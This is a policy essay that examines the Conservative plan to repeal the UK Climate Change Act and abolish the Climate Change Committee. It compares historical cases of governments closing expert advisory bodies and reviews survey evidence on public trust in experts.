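The totals are not exact. The 2008 totals probably include the tellers, the MPs who count the votes, whom the official result excludes. For 2026, Ayes and Noes' *How do MPs vote on Environment / Climate?* gives 332 to 94, while Beyond the Vote, another website that tracks divisions, gives 331 to 94. These differences do not affect the pattern. Labour and the Liberal Democrats voted almost exactly as they had in 2008, while the Conservatives went from overwhelming support to unanimous opposition.

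The government also lost a vote in the Lords the day before. According to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), peers voted by 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret that the order would raise energy prices and weaken industry, among other harms. Such a statement records disapproval but does not stop the measure.

The Conservatives then planned to propose repeal in the Commons. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a motion by Bowie for 2 September, under a procedure that gives a backbencher ten minutes to argue for a new bill. In *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, the Liberal Democrat MP Pippa Heylings writes that the bill would have abolished both the Act and the CCC, and that news of its withdrawal broke the night before the motion was due. Bowie had just become shadow energy secretary, so he was no longer a backbencher.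 Heylings suggests this may be why the bill was withdrawn, but says she does not know.

After the withdrawal, the attempt at repeal continued with a private member's bill in the 2026–27 session (UK Parliament, *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill*, 2026). It is a presentation bill, which an MP can introduce without a speech or a vote. Such bills almost never become law without the government's help, which this government will not give. MPs use them mainly to advertise a policy before an election.

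### The Conservative case, claim by claim

The Conservative briefing argues that the Act "removes democratic accountability" by putting energy policy "in the hands of the unelected Climate Change Committee".

Taken literally, that is wrong, because the CCC only advises and ministers often ignore it. In Parallel Parliament's *Carbon Budget Delivery Plan Debate* (2025), for example, an MP complained that the government had ruled out managing demand for flights despite the CCC's latest advice on the subject. The MP called this shocking, but it should reassure the CCC's critics because it shows that ministers can reject its advice.

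When the junior energy minister Katie White opened the Commons debate on the seventh budget (text in Westminster Brief), she noted that its level was in line with the CCC's advice. She also gave her own reasons, including national security and public health, and told MPs that the government had compared different pathways. She may be wrong about the benefits, but she did not use the CCC's advice to avoid defending the decision herself.

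The briefing also claims that the Act forces ministers to adopt particular policies. It cites a charge that makes gas boilers more expensive and subsidies for burning American wood in a Yorkshire power station, but the Act requires neither. The claim has some truth, though, because the Act's limit on total emissions is binding. If a government scraps a measure that would have saved 5 million tonnes a year, it must save 25 million tonnes elsewhere over a five-year budget or explain to Parliament why it will miss a legal limit. Ministers can drop any one unpopular measure much more easily than they can drop all of them.

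The complaint about the courts is weaker than it looks. The briefing lists legal challenges to the HS2 railway, a third runway at Heathrow and the government's road-building strategy. The articles it cites report that campaigners lost the HS2 and roads cases, and that the Supreme Court overturned a ruling that had blocked the runway. Even a failed challenge can cause delay and expense, so the Conservatives could fairly argue for limiting such cases. The government lost the two cases over its carbon plans, but abolishing the CCC would not remove the ministerial duties on which those rulings were based.

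Carbon budgets are less "arbitrary" than critics claim. The Act lists matters that ministers and the CCC must consider, including the economy, the public finances and fuel poverty. The seventh budget also followed largely from earlier decisions. Parliament had already legislated for cuts from 1990 levels of 78% around 2035 and 100% by 2050. A straight line between those targets gives a cut of about 85% in 2040, and the CCC recommended 87%. A different committee might have preferred slower cuts at first and faster ones later, but anyone who accepted the two earlier targets could have expected a figure close to 87%.

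The Conservatives have a better point about industry. The carbon budgets count emissions produced in Britain, so if a chemical works closes and its customers import the same chemicals, British emissions fall but global emissions may not. In *Analysis*, a response to the Commons debate for the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, George Smeeton replies that deindustrialisation began long before the Act. Employment in the production industries fell from 8.6 million in 1970 to 3.9 million in 2002. The Act therefore did not start the decline, but these figures don't show whether climate policy has made it worse since 2008.

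Supporters of the carbon budget share this worry. The Environmental Audit Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, endorsed the CCC's figure in its *8th Report* (2026) but warned that exporting emissions would defeat the purpose of carbon budgets. The committee wanted ministers to explain how they would prevent this. The government is already preparing one remedy, a charge on the carbon in imported goods. Ministers could introduce this charge, or count emissions differently, without abolishing the CCC.

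Finally, the briefing calls the CCC unaccountable for the effects of its advice on growth and energy bills. Its members do answer questions from MPs. Nigel Topping, the chair, gave evidence to the Environmental Audit Committee in January 2026 and wrote to it the next month to clarify his answers. But members can keep their jobs after answering poorly, whereas a minister may lose hers over higher bills. The Conservatives are right about that difference, though how much it matters depends on how far the advice constrains the minister.

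### How a pathway becomes the standard

The CCC's influence over policy comes mostly from its modelling. With each budget it recommends, it publishes a pathway showing how far and when emissions could fall in each part of the economy. For the seventh budget it produced a single "balanced pathway" instead of several. According to the Environmental Audit Committee, about a third of the cuts in that period come from changes in how people use energy, travel and consume.

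Ministers do not have to follow the CCC's pathway, but a minister who wants a different one must show that its emissions cuts add up, and the CCC's is the obvious comparison. If she decides against asking people to fly less, journalists will want to know which other sector will make up the difference. Answering them takes a lot of modelling, which a minister can obtain but an opposition MP with two researchers almost certainly could not.

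The pathway also affects how opponents argue. The peers' statement of regret objected that the order "requires a reduction in livestock numbers and meat and dairy consumption", but the order only caps total emissions. The peers seem to have mistaken one set of assumptions about how to meet the cap for the cap itself. Badenoch went further and told the Spectator magazine that the CCC "wants us to eat insects", which Carbon Brief says is untrue. The CCC's actual advice is milder. For example, it expects the number of air passengers to stay roughly level over the next decade and thinks further limits on demand may be necessary if other ways of cutting aviation emissions fail.

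Publishing a single pathway makes people more likely to confuse the cap on emissions with one way of meeting it. If the CCC had published one pathway in which people eat less meat and another with more spending on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, readers could have seen that either would meet the cap. The choice between them depends partly on how much people value cheap beef, and voters can judge that at least as well as climate economists can.

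Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Chair of the Climate Change Committee, Nigel Topping CMG* (2026) summarises Topping's defence of the single pathway. The Environmental Audit Committee took the single pathway as a sign that fewer ways remain to meet the target, since the country has already made the easier cuts. That may be right, but it would be more convincing if the CCC published the alternatives it rejected, with their costs, so that ministers could see whether those alternatives were physically impossible or the CCC preferred not to use them.

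### Seventeen minutes

The critics' best evidence is Parliament's record of approving climate targets with hardly any debate, which has little to do with the CCC's own conduct.

In 2019 Theresa May's government raised the 2050 target from an 80% cut to net zero. It used secondary legislation, which MPs can approve or reject but not normally amend, and which Commons rules usually limit to 90 minutes of debate. This procedure is designed mainly for technical details, but the new target required changes to almost every home and industry in the country.

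The sixth carbon budget, which required a 78% cut in emissions by the mid-2030s, got even less attention in 2021. Philip Dunne's *How should Parliament handle the Seventh Carbon Budget* (2024) reports that a small Commons committee debated it for 17 minutes and that neither House held a vote. Dunne, a Conservative who supported the Act, was chair of the Environmental Audit Committee at the time.

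A vote in parliament does little to make a decision democratic if experts proposed the standard and nobody considered another. The Climate Change Committee had advised on both the net-zero target and the sixth carbon budget, and when MPs voted in 2021, they gave little sign of having weighed its figure against alternatives. That vote provided much less democratic control than defenders of the system like to claim.

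MPs bear most of the responsibility. Conservative ministers controlled the Commons timetable in both years and could have given the measures a full day of debate, and opposition MPs could have demanded one. Dunne admits that there was "surprisingly little demand" for a debate about the policies the cuts would need. MPs may have thought that an expert committee had already done the checking, or they may have seen no point in debating something on which all the main parties agreed. The two explanations are hard to separate because the agreement and the committee began at the same time.

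Dunne's committee proposed a remedy in February 2024. Ministers would publish a draft plan for meeting the next carbon budget, select committees would spend at least three months examining it, and the CCC would report on whether it was realistic. MPs would vote only after these steps and a full day's debate. Sunak's government agreed. The CCC would have helped MPs to challenge ministers, which is almost the opposite of the role the Conservatives now accuse it of playing.

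Labour adopted part of the scheme. It invited the Environmental Audit Committee to examine the seventh budget early and published an assessment of costs and benefits before the vote. The committee also wanted the draft plan and warned that Parliament must not become a "rubber stamp". Beyond the Vote's *1st Special Report* (2026) summarises the government's reply, in which ministers accepted a debate in the main chamber but rejected or postponed several recommendations on detailed planning, citing constraints in the Act.

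That excuse is weak. The Act requires the final plan to come after the vote, but this does not seem to prevent ministers from publishing a draft beforehand. The previous government had said that doing so would not be too burdensome.

Cooper (2026) reports in *UK Government Grants MPs Greater Say Over Net Zero Carbon Budget* that MPs got half a day in June 2026 to debate the carbon budget and two related climate measures. Lords Whips, the government's list of speakers and timings in the House of Lords, allowed about 90 minutes for the debate there. This was far better than the earlier 17 minutes. But an MP who would have accepted the cap if it meant more wind farms, and rejected it if it meant more expensive flights, still could not know which she was voting for. Labour has not fixed this problem, which Sunak correctly identified in 2023.

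### The goal, its legal force and the adviser

A government could change the goal of net zero by 2050, the law that binds ministers to it, or the committee that advises on it without changing the other two, though opponents of the Act often treat all three as one. It could move the target to 2060 and ask the same committee to plan a slower route, or keep the target as a policy but remove it from law so that nobody could sue.

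The Conservatives have taken several positions on climate law and its advisory body over twenty years. Cameron wanted stronger legal force and a more powerful adviser. Sunak kept the 2050 goal, the law and the committee but complained about parliamentary procedure. Badenoch rejects all three. As the table shows, only some of her proposals address the complaint about unelected experts.

| Complaint | What it is about | What would answer it | Would abolishing the CCC answer it? |
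|---|---|---|---|
| Net zero by 2050 costs too much | The goal | A later or weaker target | No, the target would remain |
| Campaigners can take ministers to court | Legal force | Weaker duties on ministers | No, the duties would remain |
| The country gains credit for closing factories | How the Act counts emissions | Counting imports, or charging for their carbon | No |
| MPs vote before they see a plan | Parliamentary procedure | A draft plan before the vote | No, and MPs would lose an independent check on the plan |
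| Experts' preferences shape the plan | The adviser | Several costed pathways | Partly, though someone else would have to do the modelling |

If Parliament abolished the CCC but kept the rest of the Act, ministers would still have to set carbon budgets and prepare policies to meet them. They would get their figures from civil servants or consultants, who are also unelected and whose assumptions the public might never see. Abolishing the CCC alone would therefore make the value judgements hidden in those figures harder to find.

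If Parliament repealed the whole Act, the CCC would lose most of its influence, because its advice would no longer inform a legal limit. Repeal is a coherent policy for someone who rejects the goal, but the dispute is then mainly about whether the goal is worth its cost rather than about the committee.

The net zero goal is a proper subject for an election. The CCC puts the net cost of reaching it at £116 billion over 25 years, or about £70 per person per year, which is far too little to bankrupt the country. The OBR has estimated that 3°C of global warming could shrink the British economy by 8% by the early 2070s. But Britain produces only about 1% of global emissions, so it would bear its own costs in full while the benefits depended largely on other countries. Badenoch stresses this point. The usual reply is that countries that each produce 1% or less of global emissions together produce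 about a third, so the problem cannot be solved if they all wait for larger emitters to act. How much a country should pay towards a common effort that others may abandon is a value judgement that no committee can settle.

Repeal might leave ministers less free than the Conservatives suggest. The party says in its briefing that Britain would remain in the Paris Agreement, under which countries pledge to cut emissions, and that the agreement does not require targets in domestic law. Estelle Dehon, a barrister who specialises in climate cases, told Carbon Brief that repealing the Act without replacing it with similar commitments would breach several of the country's international obligations. The two positions differ less than they seem, because a government might make such commitments without putting them in a statute. It would then still have emissions targets, but Parliament would have less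 control over them than it does now.

### What defenders say, and the problem of consent

May called Badenoch's plan a "retrograde step". Lord Deben, the Conservative peer who used to chair the CCC, said every Tory leader since the Act ought to have supported it because "they invented it". Both were defending their own work, and neither remark would persuade a voter who thinks the Act was a mistake. A party may reject what its former leaders did. May's intervention is also a little awkward because critics say Parliament approved her 2019 increase in the target with little scrutiny.

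Business leaders argue that scrapping the Act would harm the economy. Companies that have invested in reliance on the carbon budgets have an obvious interest in keeping them, but that interest also makes their warning believable. Solomon Williams answers the democratic objection most directly, saying that the government "remains entirely in control of delivery choices". She is legally correct, but in saying "entirely" she overlooks how much work a minister must do to justify a plan that departs from the published pathway.

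The Environmental Audit Committee's warning is more useful than these replies because it comes from supporters of the seventh carbon budget and concerns the people the budget will affect. Earlier emissions cuts came largely from power stations, and most households hardly noticed. Future cuts depend much more on what people drive and how they heat their homes. The MPs concluded that "public consent cannot be assumed" if families pay early and benefit late.

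They gave some practical reasons. Part of the cost of climate policy is added to energy bills, and this takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones. The CCC's pathway could lower many households' running costs, but its estimates of those savings exclude the price of a heat pump or an electric car. About two-thirds of households that replace a boiler do so because the old one has broken down, and a household without heating in winter is unlikely to spend weeks comparing heat pumps.

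The MPs asked the government to pay for more of these policies from general taxation and to publish, alongside its plan for meeting the carbon budget, an assessment of who would gain and who would lose. Ministers publish that plan only after the vote, so MPs approved the carbon budget in June 2026 without seeing either.

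## How criticism of an advisory body turns into abolition

Reform UK and the Conservatives both complain about unelected experts. But Reform has settled for changing the Office for Budget Responsibility, while the Conservatives promise to abolish the Climate Change Committee.

### Criticism and backlash

Backlash here means opposition that aims to remove or disable an institution. Harsh criticism of an institution's advice, such as an economist calling the OBR's growth assumption foolish, does not count as backlash.

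The same complaint can lead to reform or abolition. In 1950 and 1951 Congress investigated the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a US government lender, and both parties concluded that outsiders had influenced its loans. As Lewis (2002) recounts in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Democrats wanted to reorganise the corporation under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

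The political scientists Alter and Zürn define backlash more strictly in *Conceptualising backlash politics*. To qualify, it must aim to return to an earlier state of affairs, pursue extraordinary goals and tactics that challenge the usual way of doing things, and have entered mainstream public debate. It often involves nostalgia, emotional appeals and the breaking of taboos. They think backlash can end by petering out, creating a lasting new division in politics, or restoring the earlier state of affairs.

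The pledge to repeal the Climate Change Act meets most of this definition. It would return the country to the position before 2008, it broke with a consensus of 17 years, and it made national news. But the Conservatives' tactics are ordinary, since they plan to win an election and pass a law. The concluding article, *Theorizing Backlash Politics* (Zürn and Alter 2020), requires only extraordinary goals *or* tactics, and the pledge meets that version. Speyer notes in *Backlash* that the definition remains contested.

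The stricter definition is useful because it shows that governments can close an advisory body without much public anger. They have closed several well-known ones without most voters hearing about it.

### Which public bodies governments close

American political scientists used to believe that government agencies rarely close. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those of 1973 and found only 27 closures. But his comparison missed agencies created after 1923 and closed before 1973, so his sample overrepresented agencies that lasted.

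Lewis avoided this by listing 426 federal agencies created from 1946 onwards and following each one until it closed or 1997 ended. By then 251 had closed, or 59% according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis gives 62%. He counted an agency as closed if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Often the work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

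He then estimated what affects an agency's "hazard", the chance that an agency still open at the start of a year will close during it. His estimates allow for unemployment, war and other influences. The hazard rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress as when the parties shared power. It more than tripled when an agency created under one party's full control came under the full control of the other.

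Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive order. Closing a statutory agency takes legislation, and these agencies have had more opportunity to win support on the committees that fund them.

Lewis left out purely advisory bodies, so his estimates mostly describe agencies that run something. But one of his examples, the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, is closer to the OBR. It annoyed members of Congress by predicting cotton prices they did not like, and angered Southern conservatives with a survey that touched on race in Mississippi. After the Republicans won the presidency in 1952, the new agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and divided its work between two other services.

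British evidence covers advisory bodies directly. In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2016) used the same kind of model as Lewis to study 723 arm's-length bodies from 1985 to 2008. They counted 420 closures, including mergers and replacements, or about 7% of existing bodies each year. The bodies that closed had lasted a median of ten years.

A purely advisory body was almost twice as likely to close in any year as an "executive" public body or a department without a minister. Advisory bodies rarely have their own budget and often have few staff, so they are easy to close. Although neither the OBR nor the CCC makes policy decisions, the government classifies both as executive bodies, which should make them safer than a part-time committee of academics.

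The body's purpose mattered too. Regulators were about half as likely to close as bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty had expected this, because a government that shuts a regulator signals to investors that its promises may not last. Bodies that supplied expertise had about a quarter lower risk of closure than the representative ones, but that estimate is too imprecise for much confidence. It also depends on judgements about each body's purpose, on which the two researchers initially agreed in only 76% of cases.

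Surprisingly, a body was no more likely to close under a government far to the left or right of the one that had created it. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero, with a margin of about 12% either way. Governments on the right closed more bodies at ordinary levels of public debt, but they were as likely to close bodies their own side had created as those created by their opponents. Governments on the left became more likely to close bodies as debt rose.

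Greasley and Hanretty suggest that parties may hold back from abolishing bodies because they expect their opponents to retaliate later, or that British governments do not design bodies to favour their own side in the first place. They also suggest that bodies may adjust to each new government just enough to save themselves, in which case some survived because they gave up part of their independence.

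I don't think this proves that a change of government is harmless, and Greasley and Hanretty warn against extrapolating. Britain changed its governing party only once between 1985 and 2008. The next change came in 2010, when the new coalition announced plans to abolish 192 public bodies. It closed the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which had advised governments for four decades, and set up the OBR at about the same time.

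The British study also does not settle how much protection a statute gives, because it compares types of body rather than their legal basis. The protection is probably weaker in Britain than the American estimate suggests. Repealing a statute in Washington normally requires the House, the Senate and the president to agree, whereas a British government with a majority usually gets its bills through. British ministers must still spend parliamentary time on closing a statutory body and defend the closure in public.

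### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies, such as genetic engineering and missile defence. Members disliked depending on the president's experts. In *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, Kunkle (1995) quotes a Republican congressman who complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by executive agencies.

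The founders of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took great care to keep it out of party politics. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. The board and the chairs of congressional committees controlled which studies it did, and a chair could request a study on behalf of the minority party. The OTA had to lay out several policy options with their consequences and could not recommend one.

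Critics complained that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would duplicate other agencies' work before it opened, and the complaint persisted. In 1979, according to the Congressional Research Service history *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Jim Sasser, the Democratic senator who oversaw its budget, passed on his colleagues' view that other agencies did the same work and that many OTA studies were "gathering dust" in a warehouse. Other critics said the office was too slow. A full study took 18 months to two years, and Robert Walker, later the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, complained that reports arrived after Congress had decided.

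Critics were angrier when they accused the OTA of bias. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that its reports were always "right in line" with the views of Ted Kennedy, a Democratic senator. Then the OTA doubted that President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls in 1984 but accused some of its staff of setting out to discredit the shield. In 1988 Jesse Helms, a Republican senator, called the OTA's work on the shield "both pernicious and distorted". The OTA's director had asked three outside analysts to review the disputed report. They advised him not to withdraw it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence.

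Richard Sclove, a more philosophical critic, thought the OTA misleadingly implied that policy analysis can be objective, even though somebody has to judge which effects are worth studying. The OTA's practice of listing several options did not remove this hidden value judgement.

This criticism did not lead Congress to close the OTA while Democrats controlled the House. The Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and Congress's own budget was an obvious place to start. The House did not appoint its members to the OTA's board. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill, called the closure "legislative rightsizing" and gave duplication as the main reason. He also said that the "OTA has done a good job", which suggests that he did not consider the agency partisan.

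The OTA had defenders in both parties. Amo Houghton, a Republican who would have chaired its board, proposed cutting its budget from $22 million to $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service. The Senate's spending committee objected that a merger would harm the Research Service. On 27 July 1995, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to disband the office, according to Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. It closed at the end of September.

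The neutrality of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) may have made it easier to abolish. Its supporters said that the new members and committee chairs hardly knew the agency because it had dealt directly with so few of them (Leary, 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*). "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," said John Gibbons, its former director. Gibbons had an interest in a flattering explanation, but this one fits the facts. Both sides in a debate often quoted the OTA's reports, and few members had a strong reason to fight for it.

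Congress closed the OTA by ending its funding. It never repealed the OTA's statute, which is still in force, but the statute did not keep the office open.

Packard had said that other agencies could do the work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, produced its first technology assessment in 2002. Sargent (2020), who wrote the Research Service's history, counts 16 such assessments by 2019, while the OTA normally released about 50 reports of various kinds each year. In 2019 the GAO set up a larger science team and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. A few members of Congress have tried to revive the OTA every couple of years, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020).

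### Hungary, Canada and Israel

Hungary's parliament created a Fiscal Council in 2008, during a financial crisis, to forecast the public finances and estimate the cost of new laws. George Kopits, a former International Monetary Fund official, led it. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in April 2010, and that autumn the council criticised the new government's budget for 2011. Within weeks Fidesz moved to cut nearly all of the council's funding, and the council lost its staff.

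Hungary's fiscal council kept its name, but from 2011 its members were the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and a chair chosen by the country's president. The new constitution then gave it a veto over the budget, which was far more formal power than the old council had, though it had almost no analysts to help it judge when to use the veto.

Hungary's new constitution ended the separate office of ombudsman for future generations. Sándor Fülöp had held the post since 2008 and investigated complaints about threats to the environment. In 2012 parliament merged four ombudsmen into one office, with a deputy for future generations who had less independence. The government could present this as a reorganization, which was harder to oppose than an outright closure.

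Canada's National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy brought together people from business, universities, trade unions and environmental groups to advise the federal government. It cost about C$5 million a year. Stephen Harper's Conservative government announced in its March 2012 budget that it would close the Round Table. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said the internet, universities and other groups could now supply similar advice.

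The Canadian government also cited duplication when it moved to close the National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy. But in May 2012 the foreign minister, John Baird, asked in the Commons why taxpayers should pay for more than ten reports promoting a carbon tax that Canadians had rejected. Baird's explanation is easier to believe, because the Round Table had recommended a carbon price in work that Stephen Harper's own government had requested, and the Conservatives campaigned against carbon taxes. Parliament abolished the Round Table through a long budget bill that changed dozens of other laws, and it closed in March 2013. Canada had no close official replacement until the government appointed a net-zero advisory body in 2021.

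Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created the Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its only commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information, comment on bills and ask for time to prepare his opinion, which let him delay legislation. Members complained about the cost and about his interference in their work. In 2006 Shinui, the party that had championed the commission, lost all its seats. Shoham's term ended the same year, nobody appointed a successor, and the Knesset later removed the commission from the law.

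### Disabling an adviser without closing it

Formal abolition is the most visible of these methods and often the last used. The OTA lost its funding, Israel's commission lost its commissioner, and Hungary's Fiscal Council kept its name but lost its staff and members. Ministers can also dismiss a body's members and appoint friendlier ones, as the US health secretary did with his vaccine advisers in 2025.

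A government that wants to avoid a fight over closing an advisory body can narrow the body's job instead. Labour set up Britain's Food Standards Agency in 2000 to restore public trust after a decade of food scares. Greasley and Hanretty describe press reports that the 2010 coalition was considering abolishing it. The agency survived, but ministers took back responsibility for food labelling, where the agency had opposed retailers' interests, and for checking that food is what the label says. Horse meat was later found in ready meals sold as beef. The National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee linked the scandal to the changes.

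New Zealand's government has used a similar approach with its Climate Change Commission, which parliament created in 2019 with support from both main parties. In 2024 the commission recommended tightening the 2050 target for methane, most of which comes from livestock, to a cut of 35–47%. Ministers had asked a separate panel what cut would avoid adding to present warming, and in October 2025 they chose a target of 14–24%, in line with the panel's findings. The next month they announced that the commission would stop advising on plans for meeting emissions budgets.

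Ministers were entitled to choose the weaker methane target, and doing so was ordinary disagreement. Removing the commission's role in future plans is closer to backlash, because it prevents advice that the government has not yet heard. An innocent explanation is that ministers should design policies and advisers should check the results. British critics of the CCC's pathway might well support the same division.

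Under a 2015 law, Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. Conservatives in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, have called for the post to be abolished. That would require new legislation, but a hostile government could weaken the office sooner through the office's budget or the choice of the next commissioner.

Ministers can also keep an advisory body but ignore it. Because they are free to reject advice, ignoring it is hard to distinguish from rejecting it unless they stop giving reasons. If reports go unanswered for years, the body has little influence left, and a later government can truthfully say that nobody would miss it.

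### Partisan, obstructive or cheap to remove

Defenders of an abolished advisory body usually say it told the government something unwelcome, while those who abolished it tend to say it was biased or unnecessary. The five cases give some support to both accounts.

| Body | Was it partisan? | Did it obstruct the government? | What did removal take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Republicans said so in the 1980s, but both parties ran it | Its missile defence work did, years earlier | Leaving it out of a spending bill |
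| Hungary's Fiscal Council | Little sign of it | Yes, by criticising the new budget | Cutting its money and changing its law |
| Canada's Round Table | Unlikely, since a former Conservative aide led it | It backed a carbon price that ministers opposed | Part of a large budget bill |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Little sign of it, though one party had championed it | It could delay bills | Not filling a vacancy |
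| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Little sign of it | Sometimes, over the environment | A new constitution, which Fidesz had the votes to pass |

Partisanship among members is the weakest explanation for abolition. David McLaughlin, who ran Canada's Round Table for most of its last years, had been chief of staff to a Conservative prime minister. These bodies were abolished because a party came to see their conclusions as the other side's policy. If the parties move apart on an adviser's subject, one of them can come to see its conclusions that way even when its members have no party loyalty, as has happened with the CCC.

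Obstruction best explains the case of Hungary's Fiscal Council, because the punishment followed so soon after the criticism. It explains cases in other countries less well. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer embarrassed Harper's government much more than the Round Table did, notably by estimating that new fighter jets would cost far more than ministers had said. The government attacked him in public, but his office survived Harper's time in power, and Parliament strengthened it in 2017. The budget officer was often in the news and opposition MPs relied on his figures, so closing his office would have looked like a cover-up.

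Governments lost few votes and little time by closing these five bodies. The same would be true of hundreds of obscure committees that no minister has ever bothered to close, so ease alone doesn't explain the closures. In Hungary and Canada the motive was an unwelcome conclusion, and in Washington it was mainly a promise to cut something.

Harper's Conservatives governed Canada from 2006 without closing the Round Table, then announced its closure ten months after winning a majority in May 2011. Party turnover alone therefore does not explain the timing. Australia's Climate Change Authority survived a similar threat because the government that wanted to abolish it could not get the bill through the Senate. Both cases are consistent with Lewis's finding that agencies are in more danger when one party controls every stage of the decision.

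### The advisers that nobody writes about

These cases are famous because they ended badly, so they can't be used to estimate how dangerous it is for an advisory body to criticise a government. Suppose that 200 advisory bodies criticise their governments over 20 years and ten of them close. A historian who studies only those ten will find that all of them had criticised ministers, and may conclude that criticism leads to closure. The actual risk was 5%, but the historian missed the other 190 bodies because their survival attracted no attention.

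Lewis thinks people believed that agencies were immortal partly because they remembered the surviving ones and had forgotten those that no longer existed, such as the Grain Futures Administration. Unlike large agencies, which get credit for surviving, small advisory bodies attract attention mostly when someone abolishes them.

A fair test would list every advisory body that existed in a given year, record which ones politicians threatened, and track what happened to each. Greasley and Hanretty tracked Britain's bodies this way but did not record threats, so we still don't know how often a threat succeeds. Researchers would also have to check more than whether a body still exists in name. Hungary's Fiscal Council is still in the constitution, so a study based on official lists could easily count it, wrongly, as a survivor.

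## What voters want experts to decide

Opponents of expert advisers say the public is tired of them, while defenders reply that the public trusts experts far more than politicians. Michael Gove, then justice secretary, gave opponents their slogan during the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, when he said people in Britain had "had enough of experts". People usually leave out the rest of his sentence, in which he complained that "organisations from acronyms", a label that fits the OBR and the CCC, kept getting things wrong.

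### Trust in experts since 2016

Ten years after Gove's remark, YouGov repeated a 2017 survey that asked Britons whether they trusted various experts on their own subjects. According to *The Remain/Leave divide in trust levels is still present*, 76% trust scientists and 62% trust weather forecasters. For economists, 37% trust them, 34% do not, and 29% gave neither answer. Only 25% trusted economists in 2017, so opinion has moved away from Gove's claim. Just 4% trust politicians, and 86% do not.

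The averages combine political groups with different levels of trust. Among people who voted to remain in the EU, 48% trust economists, compared with 26% of those who voted to leave and 19% of those who voted for Reform UK in 2024.

YouGov did not ask about the OBR, the CCC, the Climate Change Act or net zero, and trust in a profession is a poor guide to opinion of a public body. Someone may think that economists know their subject and still want the Treasury to produce the forecast, or may distrust economists but distrust chancellors more. Trust in scientists is also a poor guide to support for the CCC, since a person can accept everything scientists say about warming and still think 2050 is too early for net zero.

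A useful poll on the CCC would have separate questions about the goal, the law and the committee, which politicians often conflate. It would also report how many people had no opinion. Suppose 40% wanted to keep the committee, 30% wanted to abolish it and 30% didn't know. Supporters could say that more people want to keep it than abolish it, and opponents could say that fewer than half want to keep it. Both claims would be true, but they would leave out the undecided 30%, who might still change the result.

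### Trusting experts and giving them power

Older surveys rarely asked about the role of experts. Dommett and Pearce (2019), in *What do we know about public attitudes towards experts*, searched the main British and European survey archives and found 97 possibly relevant questions, of which only 13 were directly about experts. The table shows four of these 13.

| Survey | What experts would do | Share in favour |
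|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 60 countries, 2014 | Take decisions instead of the government | 55% |
| British Social Attitudes, 2011 | Sit in the House of Lords instead of party politicians | 61% |
| UK Public Attitudes to Science | Advise the government on scientific developments, instead of the public doing so | 70% |
| Eurobarometer, 33 countries, 2005 | Give advice that politicians rely on more | 77% |

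Support is higher for experts giving advice than for experts holding power, as defenders of advisory bodies would hope. But the surveys covered different countries in different years, so the pattern may be a coincidence. The questions also offered different alternatives. Someone sick of party politicians might support replacing them in the Lords with almost anyone, including experts. None of the four questions described a body that publishes advice ministers can reject if they give reasons.

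We also don't know whom people had in mind when they answered survey questions about experts. Dommett and Pearce point out that one respondent may imagine an academic, another a scientist in a lab coat, and another an ordinary person with an encyclopaedic knowledge of a hobby. People who like the idea of experts deciding may feel differently if the experts are three named economists.

Some of this support also changes quickly. The share of Cypriots who favoured decisions by unelected experts rose from under 30% in 2008 to about 54% in 2015, according to European Values Survey figures published by LSE (2016). Cyprus had a banking crisis in between, and people may have been judging their politicians more than their experts.

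Dommett and Pearce conclude that the evidence is broadly favourable to experts but too thin to support any strong claim about what the public thinks of them. This counts against both Gove's claim and the use of the 77% figure as a mandate.

### Who counts as a technocrat

Political scientists have tried to measure public attitudes more accurately by asking many questions and looking for patterns in the answers. Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, measured three attitudes in nine European democracies. Elitism is the belief that a capable few should lead, expertise is the belief that knowledge and evidence should guide policy, and anti-politics is the belief that parties and politicians serve themselves.

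Latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, placed about 12% of people in a technocratic group. The share was higher in southern and eastern Europe, at 13–20%. People in this group were better educated, more interested in politics and more trusting of political institutions than those in the populist group.

A follow-up used the same method on 9,006 people in seven western European countries, Australia and the United States. Bertsou, Caramani and Koedam (2026), in *The ideological profile of the technocratic citizen*, asked people how far they agreed with statements such as these:

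- "Ordinary people don't know what policies are good for them" (elitism)
- "The problems facing my country require experts to solve them" (expertise)
- "Political parties do more harm than good to society" (anti-politics)
- "Politicians need to follow the will of the people" (populism)

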